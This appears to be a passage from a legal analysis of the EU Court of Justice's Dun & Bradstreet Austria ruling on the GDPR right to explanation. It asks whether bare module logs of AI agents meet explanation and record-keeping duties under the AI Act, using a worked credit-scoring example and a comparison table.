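The Vienna court that heard CK's challenge also noticed that the information she had received described her credit standing as very good, although the actual assessment had led to her being refused a contract for €10 a month. The agency's explanation therefore seemed inaccurate as well as uninformative.

The court appointed an expert to say what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also said the agency should list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

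### Neither a formula nor a list of steps

The Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. It reasoned that the purpose of this right is to help people contest automated decisions, as the GDPR allows, and that they cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision.

The company must therefore explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The company has this duty even if the system is complex.

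The Court ruled that a company cannot comply merely by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The ruling on step-by-step descriptions matters for agents because their traces can be very long. A company that responded to a request by sending the whole trace would disclose a lot without explaining the decision.

The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful as well as plausible. "Equal weighting" is easy to understand, but it did not explain the refusal. The Court held that the agency had to explain how it had reached the result of the actual assessment, including why that result differed from the one it had given CK.

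### What different data would have changed

The judgment also suggests that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it enough for the agency to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Woodward's account calls for this kind of what-if explanation, but this one varies the person's data rather than the active module.

Suppose the phone company's agent uses a scoring tool that starts at 300 points. It adds a tenth of the customer's monthly income in euros and 10 points for each year at her current address, and subtracts 50 for each unpaid bill. The agent approves anyone with at least 500 points. A customer earns €1,800, has lived at her address for three years and has one unpaid bill on record:

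300 + 180 + 30 − 50 = 460

The company could tell her that it would have approved her with an income of €2,200, or that it would have approved her without the unpaid bill, since her score would then have been 510. Both statements are true, but the second is more useful if the bill belonged to a previous tenant, because she can contest it. If the company reported only the first, she would think she needed a pay rise. The judgment gives some protection against this, since she must also be able to understand which data the company used, including the unpaid bill.

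The company can work out such statements without a module log by rerunning the tool with different data, or by rerunning the whole agent repeatedly if a language model makes the final decision. The Court did not make this form of explanation compulsory, and left the Vienna court to decide whether it was enough for CK.

### Trade secrets

A company may object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data. The Court held that the company must then give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person seeking the explanation may see.

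Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR because the right of access must be weighed against the trade secret in each case. The result also cannot be that the person is told nothing. In the example, a judge might let the company keep its exact points secret but require it to tell the customer that the unpaid bill decided the outcome.

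### What a module log satisfies

Now suppose the phone company has only a bare module log, which reads "income check active, credit scoring active, refusal active". The table compares it with each duty, assuming that all of them apply:

| Duty | Does the log meet it? |
|---|---|
| Record events relevant to risks and monitoring | Partly, but it may omit the inputs needed to detect a problem |
| Help the deployer interpret the output and the logs | No, the provider must also supply instructions |
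| Explain the AI system's role | Partly, if it also shows what employees did |
| Explain the main elements of the decision | No |
| Make clear which personal data the company used | No, although "income check" gives a hint |
| Explain the procedure and principles actually applied | No |

The log is most useful for explaining the AI system's role. If it showed that the agent had calculated the score and an employee had then refused her, the customer would know whom to ask about each step. But the log would be the same whether her income or the unpaid bill had led to the refusal, so she could not learn from it what to contest.

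A trace that also included the tool's inputs and the score would help the company write an explanation. It would also contain the customer's personal data, so she could probably ask for a copy under her general right of access. The Court treats that right as the way to check whether data are correct, while the explanation has to make the decision understandable.

### Records for auditors

There is a good case that logs exist for auditors and need not satisfy the person affected. Recital 71, in the AI Act's introductory statement of reasons, says that records are needed to trace how systems work, verify compliance and monitor systems after sale. Article 21 requires providers, on reasoned request, to give authorities access to any logs under the providers' control. Neither Article 21 nor Article 12 gives the affected person access to the logs.

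This division makes sense because an auditor can look for patterns in error codes, version numbers and thousands of similar entries that would only confuse a customer. If a log had to be readable by everyone, developers might leave out details that an investigator needs. The Court's approach to trade secrets is similar, since an authority or judge may examine material that the person never sees.

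But a log that meets the recording duty may not be enough even for professionals. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of Article 12 and still fail to support that oversight, if the people in charge cannot use it to decide the question before them. An authority investigating the phone company would have this problem with "refusal active".

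The explanation also depends on the records, even if the customer never reads them. A company that has not saved the inputs may be unable to find out what its agent did, and might offer a plausible guess instead. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Article 86 sets no deadline for requesting an explanation, so if a customer asks after a year, the company may have lawfully deleted the logs.

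### What courts have yet to decide

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerned a credit score, not a system of modules, and interpreted the GDPR rather than the AI Act, so it is uncertain how far the Court would apply the same reasoning to Article 86. The purposes are similar, since Recital 171 of the AI Act says the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. But the wording differs, and explaining the "main elements" of a decision might require less than explaining the procedure and principles behind it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that scholars disagree about how much the GDPR itself requires and whether it should guide the reading of similar rights in consumer credit law.

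The first cases to raise Article 86 may not settle the matter. In one, a Bulgarian telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees fell under the article. In November 2024 the Sofia District Court asked the Court of Justice whether he had a right to know how the company had generated his invoices. The Court of Justice rejected a second set of questions from the same dispute as "manifestly inadmissible", because the Bulgarian court had not given enough information about why it needed an answer.

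One issue in another case, C-245/25, is whether a company meets Article 86 if an expert has checked the AI's result using professional skill and experience, according to EU Law Radar. Such a check would be a weak explanation, since an expert can confirm that a result looks right without knowing how the system produced it. Another issue in the case is whether a national court may refer questions about rules that do not apply yet. In May 2026, Smith, in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, judged that neither the 2024 Bulgarian reference nor C-245/25 could succeed on the basis of Article 86, at least for now.
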